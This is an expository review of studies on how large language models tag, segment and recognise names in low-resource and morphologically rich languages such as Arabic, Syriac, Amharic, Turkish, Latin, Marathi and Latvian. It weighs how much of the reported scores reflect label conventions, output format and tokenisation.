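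### Disagreements with the treebank

With ten examples, the gaps between Gemini and CAMeL Tools were largest in number (3.9 points), gender (3.4) and case (3.1). Adel and colleagues examined sample errors in each.

The gender and number errors mostly involve words whose form does not match their meaning. Arabic makes some plurals with an ending, as in *ijāzāt*, "vacations". Others, called broken plurals, keep the root and change the pattern, much as English turns "foot" into "feet". For example, the plural of *lajna*, "committee", is *lijān*. The word *ṭalaba*, "students", is also a broken plural, but it ends like a feminine singular noun. The version of the treebank used in the test labels gender and number by form, so the reference answer for *ṭalaba* is feminine singular. Gemini often answered masculine plural, which is what the word means.

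The prompt called these features "form gender" and "form number" but did not explain the terms, and ten examples were not enough to make them clear. An English speaker might make the same mistake if asked for the "form number" of "people", which is plural in meaning but has no plural ending. Gemini's answer breaks the annotation rule, but it does not show that the model misunderstood Arabic.

Gemini's case errors are mainly on words that the treebank labels "undefined". The treebank uses this label for many proper nouns, and for nouns and adjectives with no visible case ending, such as the word for "other". Gemini labelled 72.6% of these words correctly and CAMeL Tools 94.4%, while both scored about 98.5% on all other words. These figures imply that about 15% of words are "undefined" and that they account for almost four fifths of Gemini's case errors. Traditional Arabic grammar assigns a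 case to words like "other" from their role in the sentence, even though it isn't pronounced. A model that answers "genitive" may therefore have identified the word's role correctly and only failed to follow the treebank's labelling convention.

Adel and colleagues conclude that the real difference between Gemini and the trained tagger is smaller than the measured gap of 9.7 points. By a rough calculation, disagreements about labels could explain about seven of those points, if the gender and number errors fall on the same words and the case errors on different ones. This is an upper estimate, because the paper gives examples of the disputed gender and number labels but no count. Gemini was also 1.9 points behind on word class and 1.4 on state, and some of those errors may be real mistakes about Arabic.

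A test independent of the treebank's conventions would help settle the question. *Jais 3* (2026) includes one for traditional Arabic parsing, with 1,446 items on 38 grammatical phenomena and a short written justification for each answer. *AraLingBench* (2026) tested 35 Arabic and bilingual models and found them strong on surface features but weaker on grammar and syntax.

### Words that were not in the text

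Gemini made its strangest errors when it had to split raw text into tokens before parsing it. Adel and colleagues checked 500 sentences (6,297 tokens) by hand and counted 228 differences between Gemini's tokens and the reference. In 128 of them, Gemini had produced a token that was not in the sentence. Some of these tokens were English words, including "plus", "index", "standard" and "village". In one phrase, Gemini put the Chinese word for "breakthrough" between a preposition and its noun.

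The instructions required plus signs to mark the split pieces, so "plus" may be one of those signs spelled out, but nothing similar explains "village". Every prompt to Gemini included ten examples in the right format. The prompts in the tagging test supplied the words, so a program could easily have checked each returned word against the list. This is harder with raw text, because splitting a word correctly can change its spelling.

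Apart from the invented tokens, Gemini split Arabic words well. It split a word too much or too little 15 times, compared with 66 times for CAMeL Tools. CAMeL Tools invented no tokens, and more than half of its 372 differences were trivial punctuation differences, such as a Western question mark in place of the Arabic one.

CAMeL Tools was trained on modern news and handles older Arabic less well, so its 96.3% may not be typical. Adel and colleagues found a similar pattern in parsing when the words were already split. Given ten examples, Gemini averaged 90.1% on Classical Arabic texts such as the Quran and early odes, compared with 88.9% for the best trained parser. On modern texts, the parser scored higher, with 89.1% to Gemini's 87.2%.

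### One language, very different scores

Older studies of Arabic tagging show how much a score can depend on the test. In *Taqyim*, Alyafeai, Alshaibani and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for UPOS labels on 680 sentences from the Prague Arabic Dependency Treebank. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 75.9% and GPT-4 86.3%, while a fine-tuned encoder had reached 96.8%. The researchers tried many prompts before GPT-3.5 followed the output format, and their final prompt told it not to change, combine or remove any tokens.

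*LAraBench* (Abdelali, Mubarak and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on three other Arabic POS datasets, where its zero-shot accuracy was 47.9%, 51.1% and 40.2%. Specialised systems had scored 95.3%, 89.2% and 68.6% on the same data. These results alone may understate how well GPT-4 can tag Arabic. The texts and some of the labels differed from those in the Prague treebank. The researchers also had to write code to convert answers such as "preposition", "P" and "PRP" into the expected label, PREP, and any answer the code missed would have counted as an error.

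Adding three examples, chosen to be both relevant and varied, lowered GPT-4's accuracy on two of the datasets, to 36.7% and 32.3%, and raised it to 52.4% on the third. Three examples raised its accuracy at splitting words in news text into their parts from 25.2% to 92.7%. GPT-4 must already have learned most of what it needed about Arabic word structure, because three sentences could not have taught it. Examples helped much less with finding names. On one standard dataset, they raised GPT-4's macro F1 from 35.5% to 42.0%, compared with 88.6% for a trained system.

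GPT-4's Arabic scores therefore range from 40% to 86%, a wider gap than the one between Gemini 3.1 Pro's best and worst African languages. A single low score in a low-resource language is weak evidence that the language caused it until someone has ruled out problems with the prompt, the labels and the scoring.

### Rare forms in a common language

The root-and-pattern system itself does not seem to be the obstacle for the largest models. In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) invented 20 Arabic roots, so models could not have memorised the answers, and asked models to combine each root with five real patterns. GPT-4o got 97% of the 100 words right and GPT-4 got 92%. The other models scored between 10% (Llama 3) and 52% (Fanar, a model built for Arabic).

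Language models read text in pieces that often ignore the boundaries between roots, prefixes and suffixes, and some researchers have blamed this for poor results in languages like Arabic. Alakeel and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how well a model's pieces match the grammar and how well it forms words. GPT-4 splits an Arabic news word into four pieces on average, more than any other model in the study, yet it came second at forming words. However, the task specified the word pattern, whereas a tagger has to recognise it in text without short vowels.

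Applying a known pattern is also easier than choosing the right form from a description. Reda and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a dictionary form and a set of grammatical features and asked for the matching word, which is tagging in reverse. With ten examples in the prompt, it got 67.0% right without short vowels and 51.9% with them. Ignoring short vowels, it was right on 88.1% of forms that occur between 100,000 and a million times in a large word-frequency list, and on 71.1% of forms that are not in the list. Rare combinations of features were also harder, even though they apply to thousands of words.

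GPT-5.4 did worst on items that asked for a nonexistent form. These made up about 13% of the items, and it correctly answered that the form does not exist in only 12.5% of them. For example, *maktab*, "office", has no feminine, and adding the feminine ending produces *maktaba*, which means "library".

The test deliberately includes many rare forms, so its scores are a poor guide to performance on ordinary text. But it does show a limit to using Arabic as a control. Reda and colleagues calculate that 36,101 Arabic dictionary words could produce up to 4.4 billion forms once attached pieces are included. No collection of text contains more than a small fraction of them, so a model can lack examples of a particular form even in a language with plenty of text. The problem is likely to be worse in Syriac and Amharic, which also build words from roots and patterns and have far less text.

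## Syriac, Old Georgian, Classical Armenian and Amharic: several grammatical units in one written word

Syriac was a major literary language of the early Christian Middle East. Like Arabic, it builds words from roots and patterns and attaches short words to longer ones. "To his house" is a single word, *lbyth*, made up of *l-* "to", *byt* "house" and *-h* "his". Universal Dependencies treebanks usually separate such pieces before a model tags them. *Under-resourced studies of under-resourced languages* (Vidal-Gorène, Kindt and Cafiero, 2026) tested models that had to separate the pieces themselves. With no labelled text, GPT-4o tagged 81.1% of words correctly in Ancient Greek, 78.1% in Classical Armenian, 75.4% in Old Georgian and only 39.6% in Syriac.

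Unfamiliar labels and a fragile output format probably account for much of the Syriac gap, though words that contain several units also matter. Much of the gap has been attributed to these words, on the grounds that models find them hard to split because they read text in pieces that ignore grammar. The evidence that the way models divide text contributes to the gap is even weaker than the evidence for the joined words, at least for tagging.

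### One word, several tags

The labels come from GREgORI, a project of the Université catholique de Louvain that annotates texts of the Christian East. Its tagset has about 60 tags, including separate ones for "I" and "we". When a word contains several units, the annotators join their tags with @.

| Language | Word | Pieces | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian | *zastwacsn*, "the gods" (as object) | *z-* object marker, *astwacs* "gods", *-n* "the" | preposition @ common noun @ demonstrative pronoun |
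| Georgian | *chemgan*, "from me" | *chem-* "me", *-gan* "from" | personal pronoun @ preposition |
| Syriac | *lbyth*, "to his house" | *l-* "to", *byt* "house", *-h* "his" | particle @ noun @ personal pronoun |

To tag *lbyth* correctly, a model has to find all three pieces and label each one in order. One mistake makes the whole word wrong, as with the feature bundles in Arabic.

For each word, the models filled in a table row with its dictionary form and tag. The prompt listed the permitted tags and showed one example of a split word, which is slightly more help than a strict zero-shot test allows. In the few-shot versions, each example was a single word, and five examples were the first five words of a training text. The test passage, about 300 words long, came from a different work. For Syriac, the examples came from Jacob of Serugh's homilies and the test passage from a legend, the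 *History of the Rechabites*.

The last column gives the accuracy of PIE, a small neural tagger that Vidal-Gorène and colleagues trained on 5,000 labelled words of each language.

| Language | Joined words in test | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 5 words | GPT-4o, 500 words | Mistral Large, no examples | Mistral Large, 500 words | PIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.3% | 81.1% | 83.3% | 93.7% | 80.1% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
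| Armenian | 17.5% | 78.1% | 79.8% | 87.1% | 66.9% | 72.9% | 46.1% |
| Georgian | 1.6% | 75.4% | 73.2% | 84.2% | 83.6% | 86.9% | 56.1% |
| Syriac | 46.5% | 39.6% | 54.9% | 71.1% | 36.2% | 72.8% | 51.8% |

With 300 words, each score could be off by about five points in either direction, so GPT-4o's zero-shot scores on Greek, Armenian and Georgian are too close to rank. But its drop on Syriac is far larger than chance would explain. PIE is a weak baseline here, since the same kind of tagger has exceeded 92% on Armenian, Georgian and Syriac with other GREgORI data. GPT-4o and Mistral Large date from 2024, and current models would probably score higher.

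### How much the joined words explain

Vidal-Gorène and colleagues call the share of joined words, those containing several grammatical units, a major predictor of errors. Syriac has by far the most joined words and the lowest scores. The other languages do not follow this pattern. Armenian has ten times as many joined words as Georgian, but GPT-4o did no worse on Armenian.

GPT-4o scored 39.6% on the Syriac test, where 53.5% of words contain one grammatical unit and the rest join several. If it got every joined word wrong, it must have got 74% of the single-unit words right, which is about its score on Georgian. Joined words could therefore explain nearly all of the gap between its Syriac and Georgian scores, but only if GPT-4o failed on all of them.

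If its errors are independent, a model that labels 80% of units correctly would get 64% of two-unit words right, and 73% of all the words in the Syriac test. The need to label every unit in a word correctly therefore does not explain the further fall from 73% to 40%.

Label names may partly explain why five Syriac example words raised GPT-4o's score by 15 points, compared with about two points for Greek and Armenian. As in isiXhosa, the examples probably taught the model more about the labels than about the language, and GREgORI uses different labels for Syriac than for the other three languages. The most common tags in the Syriac test are NOUN (15.6% of words), PART@NOUN (14.6%) and ADJ (11.3%). The tag list that Vidal-Gorène and colleagues publish doesn't include NOUN or ADJ, only the other languages' labels, N+Com for common nouns and A for adjectives.

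If the prompt contained that list, a model that followed the instruction to use only listed tags would have got at least 41.5% of the Syriac words wrong, however good its Syriac. The published list may be incomplete, but none of the five models in the study scored above 47% on this passage without examples, as we would expect if a label were missing. Syriac verbs pose a similar problem because their patterns are tagged V1 to V33, and a model can hardly guess which number goes with which pattern.

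The labels cannot explain all the errors, because GPT-4o also struggled with dictionary forms, which involve no tags. Without examples, it got only 25.4% of them right in Syriac, compared with 89.1% in Greek. With 500 example words, the Syriac figure rose to 64.1%. To give the dictionary form of *lbyth*, a model still has to split the word and follow the project's rules for writing each piece.

### Errors of format and errors of analysis

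Vidal-Gorène and colleagues also checked some answers by hand, though they describe this review as very limited. In Syriac, mistakes with the @ sign often misaligned the table rows with the text, so a correct tag could end up beside the wrong word. In Armenian, the models tended to replace classical spellings with modern reformed ones, which makes the dictionary form wrong but not the tag. The researchers recommend a format such as JSON for future work, to separate the answer's structure from its content.

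Several scores look like the result of such slips. Mistral Large's accuracy on Greek fell from 80.1% to 55.6% when the prompt included five example words, which would not have reduced the model's knowledge of Greek. GPT-4o-mini gave 74.2% of the words in one Greek passage the right tag but only 16.6% the right dictionary form, compared with 52.3% in another Greek passage. OpenAI's o1-mini tagged 57.7% of one Georgian passage correctly with no examples but only 13.3% with 500. Adel and colleagues avoided most of this problem in their Arabic tagging test by supplying a fixed list of words.

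Format cannot explain GPT-4o's lower score in Georgian so easily, because Georgian has almost no joined words. Even with 500 examples, GPT-4o scored 9.5 points lower in Georgian than in Greek, a larger gap than chance would easily produce. Vidal-Gorène and colleagues suggest that the models need more Georgian in pretraining than they have had, because its grammar is agglutinative and GREgORI leaves most of it unsplit. That may be true of GPT-4o, but Mistral Large tagged Georgian better than Greek with every number of examples, so Georgian is not hard for all of these models.

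The label for Georgian verbs may also have caused errors. About 20% of the Georgian words are tagged V+Mas, for masdar, a verbal noun like "going". Verbs make up only 18 or 19% of the Greek and Armenian words, so the annotators probably used V+Mas for ordinary verbs as well, perhaps because they list a Georgian verb under its masdar. A model that always chose the plain verb tag V instead would lose about 20 points. Mistral Large scored 83.6% with no examples, so it can't have made this mistake every time, but GPT-4o scored 75.4% and could have.

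The reference tags also add some uncertainty, because they came from a mixture of rules and trained taggers. The study does not establish its claim that the models reason about the structure of words they have not seen. The claim is based on only about 42% of the Syriac test words sharing a dictionary form with the training text. But GPT-4o saw at most 500 words of that text, and it may have seen any number of the other test words in pretraining.

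### Taking Amharic and German words apart

Amharic, a Semitic language of Ethiopia, joins the parts of a word even more tightly. *Extracting Linguistic Information from Large Language Models* (Temesgen, Di Marco and Fraser, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B could split words into their parts and label each one. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right. The reference answers came from rule-based analysers of Amharic and German.

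With no examples, GPT-4o and Llama scored at or near zero on Amharic nouns and verbs. Adding examples to the prompt improved accuracy on nouns but helped much less with verbs. With ten examples, GPT-4o reached only 36% on verbs, and Llama barely improved. Results were better for German, especially for adjectives. Going from five examples to ten raised German tagging accuracy by 13 points for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama.

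The Amharic word *kalasaqäh*, "if it hasn't made you laugh", has six parts. The letter *ä* is a short vowel different from *a*.

| Part | Meaning | GPT-4o | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| *kä* | if | *ka* | *ka* |
| *al* | not | *la* | *al* |
| *as* | make | *a* | missing |
| *saq* | laugh | *saq* | *säqäh*, for the last three parts |
| *ä* | it | missing | |
| *h* | you | *əh* | |

GPT-4o found the verb and roughly where the other parts were, but it copied the sounds as they appear in the finished word. The script makes this error easy to make. Each Amharic character stands for a consonant together with its vowel, and this word has five characters, *ka-la-sa-qä-h*. The character *ka* combines the *k* of "if" with the *a* of "not", and *la* combines the *l* of "not" with the *a* of "make". Four of the five boundaries between parts fall inside a character, and only the one before *h* falls between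 characters.

Temesgen and colleagues suggest that the near-zero scores may mean the models lack basic knowledge of how Amharic builds words. The prompt may also have contributed. In their reference analysis of the Amharic for "it was not broken", the ending for "it" is tagged PRON and both halves of the negation are tagged ADV. But the Amharic prompt explains PRON as the label for a proper noun, and few linguists would guess the ADV tags. The reference also expects the underlying *kä* where the word has *ka*. Examples can reveal such rules, but ten were clearly not enough for verbs.

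A test on whole sentences supports this doubt. The models had to mark the subject, object and indirect object of a verb in ten languages. GPT-4o did comparatively well on Amharic when it could label whole words, although the sentences were short. Both models had much more trouble when they had to label parts of words. "She gave me" is one word in Amharic, for example, and they had to label the piece for "she" as the subject and the piece for "me" as the indirect object. A model can therefore identify the role of an Amharic word in a sentence and still fail to split the word correctly.

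German is useful for comparison because it uses the Latin alphabet and has plenty of text. *Größenänderungen* means "changes in size", and the correct analysis is *Größe* ("size"), *ändern* ("change") and the noun ending *-ung*. GPT-4o answered *groß* ("big"), an adjective ending *-en*, *änder* and *-ung*. Leaving the *-n* off *ändern* breaks a rule about giving verbs in their dictionary form, but reading "size" as the adjective "big" is a mistake of analysis that neither an unfamiliar script nor a shortage of text can explain.

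### How a model cuts up text

A program called a tokeniser divides text into pieces, called subwords, and the language model receives one number for each piece instead of its letters. Most tokenisers build their list of pieces by byte-pair encoding (BPE) or a similar method. BPE starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces in a large body of text into a new piece, until the list reaches a set size. The table shows BPE on a text of three words, with ties settled arbitrarily.

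| Merge | *walk* | *walked* | *talked* |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | w·a·l·k | w·a·l·k·e·d | t·a·l·k·e·d |
| a + l | w·al·k | w·al·k·e·d | t·al·k·e·d |
| al + k | w·alk | w·alk·e·d | t·alk·e·d |
| w + alk | walk | walk·e·d | t·alk·e·d |
| e + d | walk | walk·ed | t·alk·ed |

After four merges, BPE has produced the verb *walk* and the past ending *-ed* purely by counting, but also the meaningless piece *alk*. In languages that string affixes together, frequent pieces are often meaningful, but not always.

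A piece always consists of neighbouring characters, which causes problems in Amharic. The four words below come from the root *s-b-r*, "break". Amharic writing does not mark doubled consonants.

| Word | Meaning | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| *säbbärä* | he broke | sä·bä·rä |
| *täsäbbärä* | it was broken | tä·sä·bä·rä |
| *säbari* | breaker | sä·ba·ri |
| *säbabbäru* | they broke into pieces | sä·ba·bä·ru |

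A tokeniser that has learned the Amharic word *säbärä* ("he broke") as one piece can reuse it in "it was broken". But "breaker" shares only the character *sä* with *säbärä*, because a computer treats *bä* and *ba* as unrelated symbols. No piece can stand for *s-b-r* alone, however large the vocabulary. Syriac writers leave out most vowels, so the boundaries between grammatical units in *lbyth* fall between letters, and a tokeniser could in principle split the word there. The Amharic explanation therefore does not apply to the Syriac errors.

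Tokenisers also split text in low-resource languages into more tokens, because the merges come mostly from English. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that Bangla, Hindi and Urdu need three to four times as many tokens as English. Characters missing from the list are split into bytes, the units in which computers store text. *Efficiency Measured in English* (2026) reports that, as a result, 93.6% of the tokens that the small open model TinyLlama receives for text in Odia, an Indian language, carry no information about words. The usual check misses this problem because it counts characters that the tokeniser could not encode, and bytes can encode any character.

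Other ways of dividing text also have drawbacks. *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) notes that a list of whole Turkish words would be enormous and still miss many forms, while single characters produce much longer sequences and hide the boundaries between affixes.

### Experiments that change the pieces

The direct way to test whether tokenisation causes errors is to train otherwise identical models with different tokenisers. In *FIDEL*, Reda and Pinter (2026) did this for languages written in the Ethiopic script. They split each character into a consonant and a vowel marker, and in some versions also moved the vowel patterns so that the symbols of the root were adjacent. They then trained encoders from scratch for each version on the same 385 megabytes of text and fine-tuned them on several tasks.

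For Amharic POS tagging, the choice of tokens made almost no difference. With a vocabulary of 64,000 pieces, the encoder with ordinary tokens had a weighted F1, an average that counts common labels more heavily, of 94.3. The altered versions scored between 94.0 and 94.3, except for one that applied the two steps in the wrong order and did worse on every task. With 16,000 pieces, ordinary tokens scored 94.1 and the altered versions scored between 93.4 and 94.7, which is within the normal variation between training runs.

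Exposing the root helped more with recognising names than with tagging. The best version raised entity-span F1 from 61.1 to 63.6 with the larger list and from 62.8 to 65.8 with the smaller one. Reda and Pinter think that recognising a name depends mostly on recognising the stem. Tagging depends more on affixes and position, which an ordinary tokeniser leaves visible often enough. The tagging test may also understate the problem, because the Amharic treebank has often already separated the attached pieces.

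Reda and Pinter then applied the Amharic taggers to Ge'ez, the old liturgical language of Ethiopia, without any Ge'ez labels. Accuracy stayed between 36% and 39% with every tokeniser they tried. Better tokenisation did not fix the transfer, even though the two languages share a script and have related grammar.

The strongest evidence that roots matter comes from *What Do Tokenizer Comparisons Measure?* (Antall and Saha, 2026). It gave Amharic words a separate token for the root and compared this with a control that assigned each word a random root. Both versions split words into the same number of pieces, so they differed only in whether related words shared a root token. Real roots raised F1 for finding names by 4.9 points over the control. A second team of programs, using new code and a different source of roots, found a gain of 4.7 points.

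The gain over ordinary BPE was much less steady, at 9.1 points in the first experiment and an inconclusive 1.3 in the second, where splitting words more finely lowered the score by almost as much as the roots raised it. Finer splitting by itself helped Amharic up to a point but always hurt Hausa, which uses Latin letters. The results also depended on how the program labels a word made of several tokens. The root tokeniser looked slightly worse than BPE when the program used only the first token, and much better when it averaged all of them.

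These models have only one to two million parameters and were trained on 1,750 labelled sentences. Even the better ones found few names correctly, with F1 scores around 26 in the first experiment. A root token probably helps such a model because it pools evidence from related forms that are each rare in the data. A large language model has seen far more forms and may learn the relation between *säbbärä* and *säbari* from their contexts. Antall and Saha leave open whether root tokens still help after large-scale pretraining.

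They also cite a 2025 comparison of 70 languages by Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, in which the match between tokens and meaningful parts of words explained little of how well models performed. Alakeel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for Arabic. Researchers cannot retrain GPT-4o with a different tokeniser, so the evidence for large models remains indirect. For tagging, the controlled results give little reason to rank tokenisation above missing text or unfamiliar labels as a cause of failure.

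### Invented words

In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) asked models to build words from real and invented roots in Turkish and Finnish, which are both agglutinative.

In one Turkish item, the root is *ihek*, a nonsense word that the prompt defines as *emek*, "labour". The affixes are given out of order: *in* ("of"), *imiz* ("our"), *ler* (plural) and *çi* ("-er"). Only one of their 24 possible orders makes the right word, *ihekçilerimizin*, "of our labourers". Each prompt included five solved examples.

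| Affixes in the Turkish word | GPT-4, real root | GPT-4, invented root | Native speakers, real root | Native speakers, invented root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.0% | 96.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 66.0% | 55.5% | 100% | 95% |
| 5 | 40.0% | 23.9% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 20.6% | 10.1% | 90% | 80% |
| Average over 1 to 7 | 54.2% | 43.9% | 97.1% | 95.0% |

In Finnish, GPT-4 averaged 44.2% on real roots and 34.4% on invented ones, while native speakers scored 85.0% and 83.3%. GPT-4 scored about ten points lower on invented roots in each language, so memory did help it, but even on real roots it was about 40 points behind the native speakers. It did worse as words got longer, while word length hardly affected people. The human figures are rough because the speakers judged only ten words of each length.

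Ismayilzada and colleagues also tested whether the tokeniser caused GPT-4's difficulty. They replaced the real affixes in the prompt with the pieces into which GPT-4's tokeniser cuts the finished word. If the mismatch between tokens and affixes had been the obstacle, GPT-4 should have done better, but it scored about the same. This evidence is no more than suggestive, because the test used only real Turkish roots and changed only the pieces listed in the prompt. Putting the affixes in the right order helped much more, by up to 20 points, so GPT-4's main difficulty was working out the order.

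GPT-4 did much better with Alakeel and colleagues' invented Arabic roots, perhaps because that task left it nothing to put in order.

GPT-4 was better at recognising word forms, which is closer to tagging, than at building them. When asked whether a Turkish word was correctly built, it scored a macro F1 of 91.6 for real roots and 78.8 for invented ones, compared with about 99 for native speakers. Some of its errors came from confusing a form with another word spelled the same way, much as it had taken the Guajajara verb *oho* for an English interjection. Given the verb *bağır*, "shout", with the affixes *-sa* and *-k*, it rejected *bağırsak*, "if we shout", because the same letters also spell the Turkish word for "intestine".

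## Named entities in Latin, Marathi and Latvian: finding names and choosing their type

The Latin word *gloria* means "glory", but to an English reader Gloria is a woman's name. A model that marks *gloria* as a person mistakes an ordinary word for a name, which is a detection error. Marking "the Bank of Uganda" instead of "Bank of Uganda" is a boundary error, and calling the bank a place is a type error. A single F1 score cannot show which of these errors a model made.

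Experiments in Latin, Marathi and Latvian are detailed enough to partly separate errors in finding names from errors in choosing their type. In Latin and Marathi, the models mostly marked too many words as names. In Latvian, they found persons easily but had trouble with the boundaries of long names and with types such as events and products.

### Designs and scores

*Transfer Learning for Named Entity Recognition of Classical Latin through LLM Prompting* (Chan, 2026) tests Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in EvaLatin 2026, a competition in processing Latin. The competition had two label sets, one with 11 broad types and one with 28 fine-grained types. Chan's prompts defined every type and asked for a label for each token. On a sample of about 2,900 tokens, Chan compared prompts with no examples and few-shot prompts with three. Chan entered only the few-shot prompts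 in the official test, about 26,000 tokens of Tacitus, Pliny the Elder and Ovid, and they took first place with both label sets.

Marathi, an Indo-Aryan language of western India, has more than 83 million speakers but little labelled text. Ingle, Ghode and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-based Models vs. Large Language Models for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition*, tested four models on 500 sentences of Marathi news without giving them examples. They compared the results with those of MahaBERT, an encoder pretrained on Marathi, which they fine-tuned on hand-labelled names. They scored single tokens rather than whole names, so their figures cannot show boundary errors.

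Šostaks, Rikačovs and colleagues ran two experiments on Latvian, which has about 1.5 million native speakers. *Using LLM-s for Zero-Shot NER for Morphologically Rich Less-Resourced Languages* (2025) describes the first, in which they asked five models to list the persons, places and organisations in a text, with a separate prompt for each type. *Improving NER State-of-the-Art for Latvian with LLM and Few-Shot Learning* (2025) describes the second, which used a single prompt for eight types, with and without examples.

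The table gives strict F1 for Latin and the published F1 for Marathi and Latvian. The last column gives the F1 of a fine-tuned encoder (LaBERTa for Latin, MahaBERT for Marathi and LVBERT for Latvian).

| Language and types | Model | No examples | With examples | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin sample, 11 types | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.2% | 78.5% | – |
| Latin sample, 11 types | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.4% | 84.4% | – |
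| Latin official test, 11 types | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 89.5% | 74.9% |
| Latin official test, 11 types | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 90.8% | 74.9% |
| Marathi | Gemini | 69% | – | 91% |
| Marathi | Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | – | 91% |
| Latvian, 3 types | Llama 3.1 405B | 76.6% | – | 82.6% |
| Latvian, 3 types | GPT-4o | 71.9% | – | 82.6% |
| Latvian, 8 types | o3-mini | 72% | 84% | 82.6% |
| Latvian, 8 types | GPT-4o | 64% | 79% | 82.6% |

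The encoder column is only a rough guide for Latin and Latvian. LaBERTa's training data had labels for only three of the 11 Latin types, and LVBERT was trained and tested on Latvian labels that contain many mistakes. For the second Latvian study, Šostaks and colleagues made the reference labels for 2,200 sentences by correcting a language model's output, which favours the language models. They also scored o3-mini and GPT-4o against different numbers of names (1,657 and 1,348, by their counts of hits and misses), so those two scores are not strictly comparable.

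Examples helped far more in Latvian than in Latin, but when Šostaks and colleagues removed the examples, they also removed several rules, such as treating "since last year" as one time expression and including quotation marks in the name. They also left out of the score the roughly 2% of answers that were malformed without the examples and rules. The Latin gains of one to four points come from a sample with fewer than 90 names, so a single name shifts recall by more than a point.

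### Ordinary words marked as names

Chan's precision and recall figures imply that the Latin sample had 87 names, though the text gives 86. Given the 11 broad types and no examples, Gemini marked 102 words or phrases as names. It got 73 exactly right, and four more had the right type but the wrong boundaries. The other 25 marks were wrong, but only ten names were left without a correct type. Even if ten of the wrong marks were on those names, about 15 must have been on ordinary words. The same calculation for Claude gives at least five.

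Chan blames the models' English and Romance training data, with *gloria* as the main example. Modern editions of Latin texts capitalise names, so a lower-case *gloria* in the middle of a sentence is a clue that the word is a common noun. In Seneca's *Gloria umbra virtutis est*, "glory is the shadow of virtue", the word starts the sentence, so its capital letter doesn't show whether it is a name. The object form *gloriam* is less likely to be mistaken for a name, since it does not look like an English one.

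This is the same kind of false match as GPT-4's reading of Guajajara *oho* as an interjection, and Chan does not count how often it happened either. Some cases are hard even for a Latinist, because the prompt counts deities as persons and the Romans worshipped both Victory (*Victoria*) and Fortune (*Fortuna*).

The models marked too many words as names in Marathi as well. Gemini's recall was 85% and its precision 61%, and the Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern with lower scores. Ingle and colleagues point out that Marathi, like Bodo, is written without capitals. The Marathi word *ākāś* means "sky" and is also a man's name with the same spelling. But MahaBERT reached 90% precision, so a model that has learned from labelled Marathi can identify names accurately without capitals.

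Gemini's reported F1 of 69% is slightly below the 71% calculated from its precision and recall. This suggests that the figures are averages over the name types. If so, false alarms in one or two rare types could explain much of the low precision.

Some of the Marathi errors are unrelated to the language. The models sometimes skipped or merged tokens, which puts labels on the wrong words. When Ingle and colleagues joined four unrelated test sentences into one input, Llama's F1 fell from 64% to 49% and Gemma 2 9B's from 58% to 35%, while Gemini's fell one point and MahaBERT's three. The script and grammar were the same, so the longer input probably caused the smaller models' drop.

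In Latvian, which has capital letters, the models sometimes relied on them too much. They missed short or unusual names such as *Sī*, the Latvian spelling of Xi, at the start of a sentence, where any word would have a capital. They also mistook bare numbers for sums of money. GPT-4o found all eight sums in its test sentences but also marked 18 other expressions as money.

### A particle that announces a person

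In Tagalog and Cebuano, two languages of the Philippines, the grammar can help a model find names. In the Tagalog *Pumunta si Maria sa Cebu*, "Maria went to Cebu", the particle *si* shows that a person's name follows. *Ni* does the same in *Inahit ni John ang sarili niya*, "John shaved himself". Cebuano has the same particles but drops them more often.

In *Meta-Pretraining for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Named Entity Recognition...*, Africa, Salhan and colleagues (2025) pretrained small models of 11 to 570 million parameters only on English text. In about half of the pretraining steps, they replaced next-word prediction with a task in which the model had to tell 32 hidden words apart after seeing four examples of each, and training rewarded it for adapting quickly. They then fine-tuned each model on text with labeled names in languages such as Slovak and Croatian, and tested it on Tagalog and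 Cebuano.

The practice raised F1 at every model size. When only the final labelling layer learns from the Slovak or other labels, the gain is 2 to 6 points according to the abstract but 1 to 2 according to the results section. Africa and colleagues examined in detail one medium-sized model fine-tuned on Slovak. Its F1 for persons reached 60 to 70%, while places and organisations stayed at zero. The Slovak data has 2,277 persons, 277 places and 153 organisations, and 88% of the persons are single words, so the labelling layer had few examples of anything else to learn from.

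Gains were largest for one-word person names next to *si* or *ni*. However, these particles come before only 11.3% of the person names in the Tagalog test and 5.8% in the Cebuano test, so they cannot explain most of the score. The occurrence of names such as Maria and John in the English pretraining text probably matters more. Hiding the particles and testing again would separate the two explanations, but Africa and colleagues leave that for later work.

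### Where a name begins and ends

Finding where names begin and end caused little trouble in Latin. With the broad types and no examples, counting any overlap with a name of the right type as correct added only four correct answers for Gemini and three for Claude.

In Latvian the boundaries are harder, partly because names change their endings. In the Latvian for "Jānis Bērziņš signs a marriage contract with Anna Kalniņa", the second name appears as *Annu Kalniņu*. A model that answers *Anna Kalniņa* identifies the right person but returns words that are not in the text. In their first study, Šostaks and colleagues asked for both forms and accepted either, which kept most errors of this kind out of the score.

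Quotation marks lowered scores more than case endings did. Models often dropped the quotation marks around company names, so their answers did not match the reference. After the researchers removed quotation marks and stray spaces from the reference, Llama 3.1 405B's score rose from 50.0% to 69.0% on organisations and from 76.6% to 81.3% overall. It scored 91.0% on persons.

Other boundary errors do involve grammar. In *Latvijas Republikas Valsts ieņēmumu dienests* (State Revenue Service of the Republic of Latvia), the ending *-as* on the first two words means "of" and ties them to the rest, but the models often marked the republic as a place and only the remaining words as an organisation. A similar question comes up in English with "Uganda" in "Bank of Uganda", so the case ending is only part of the difficulty.

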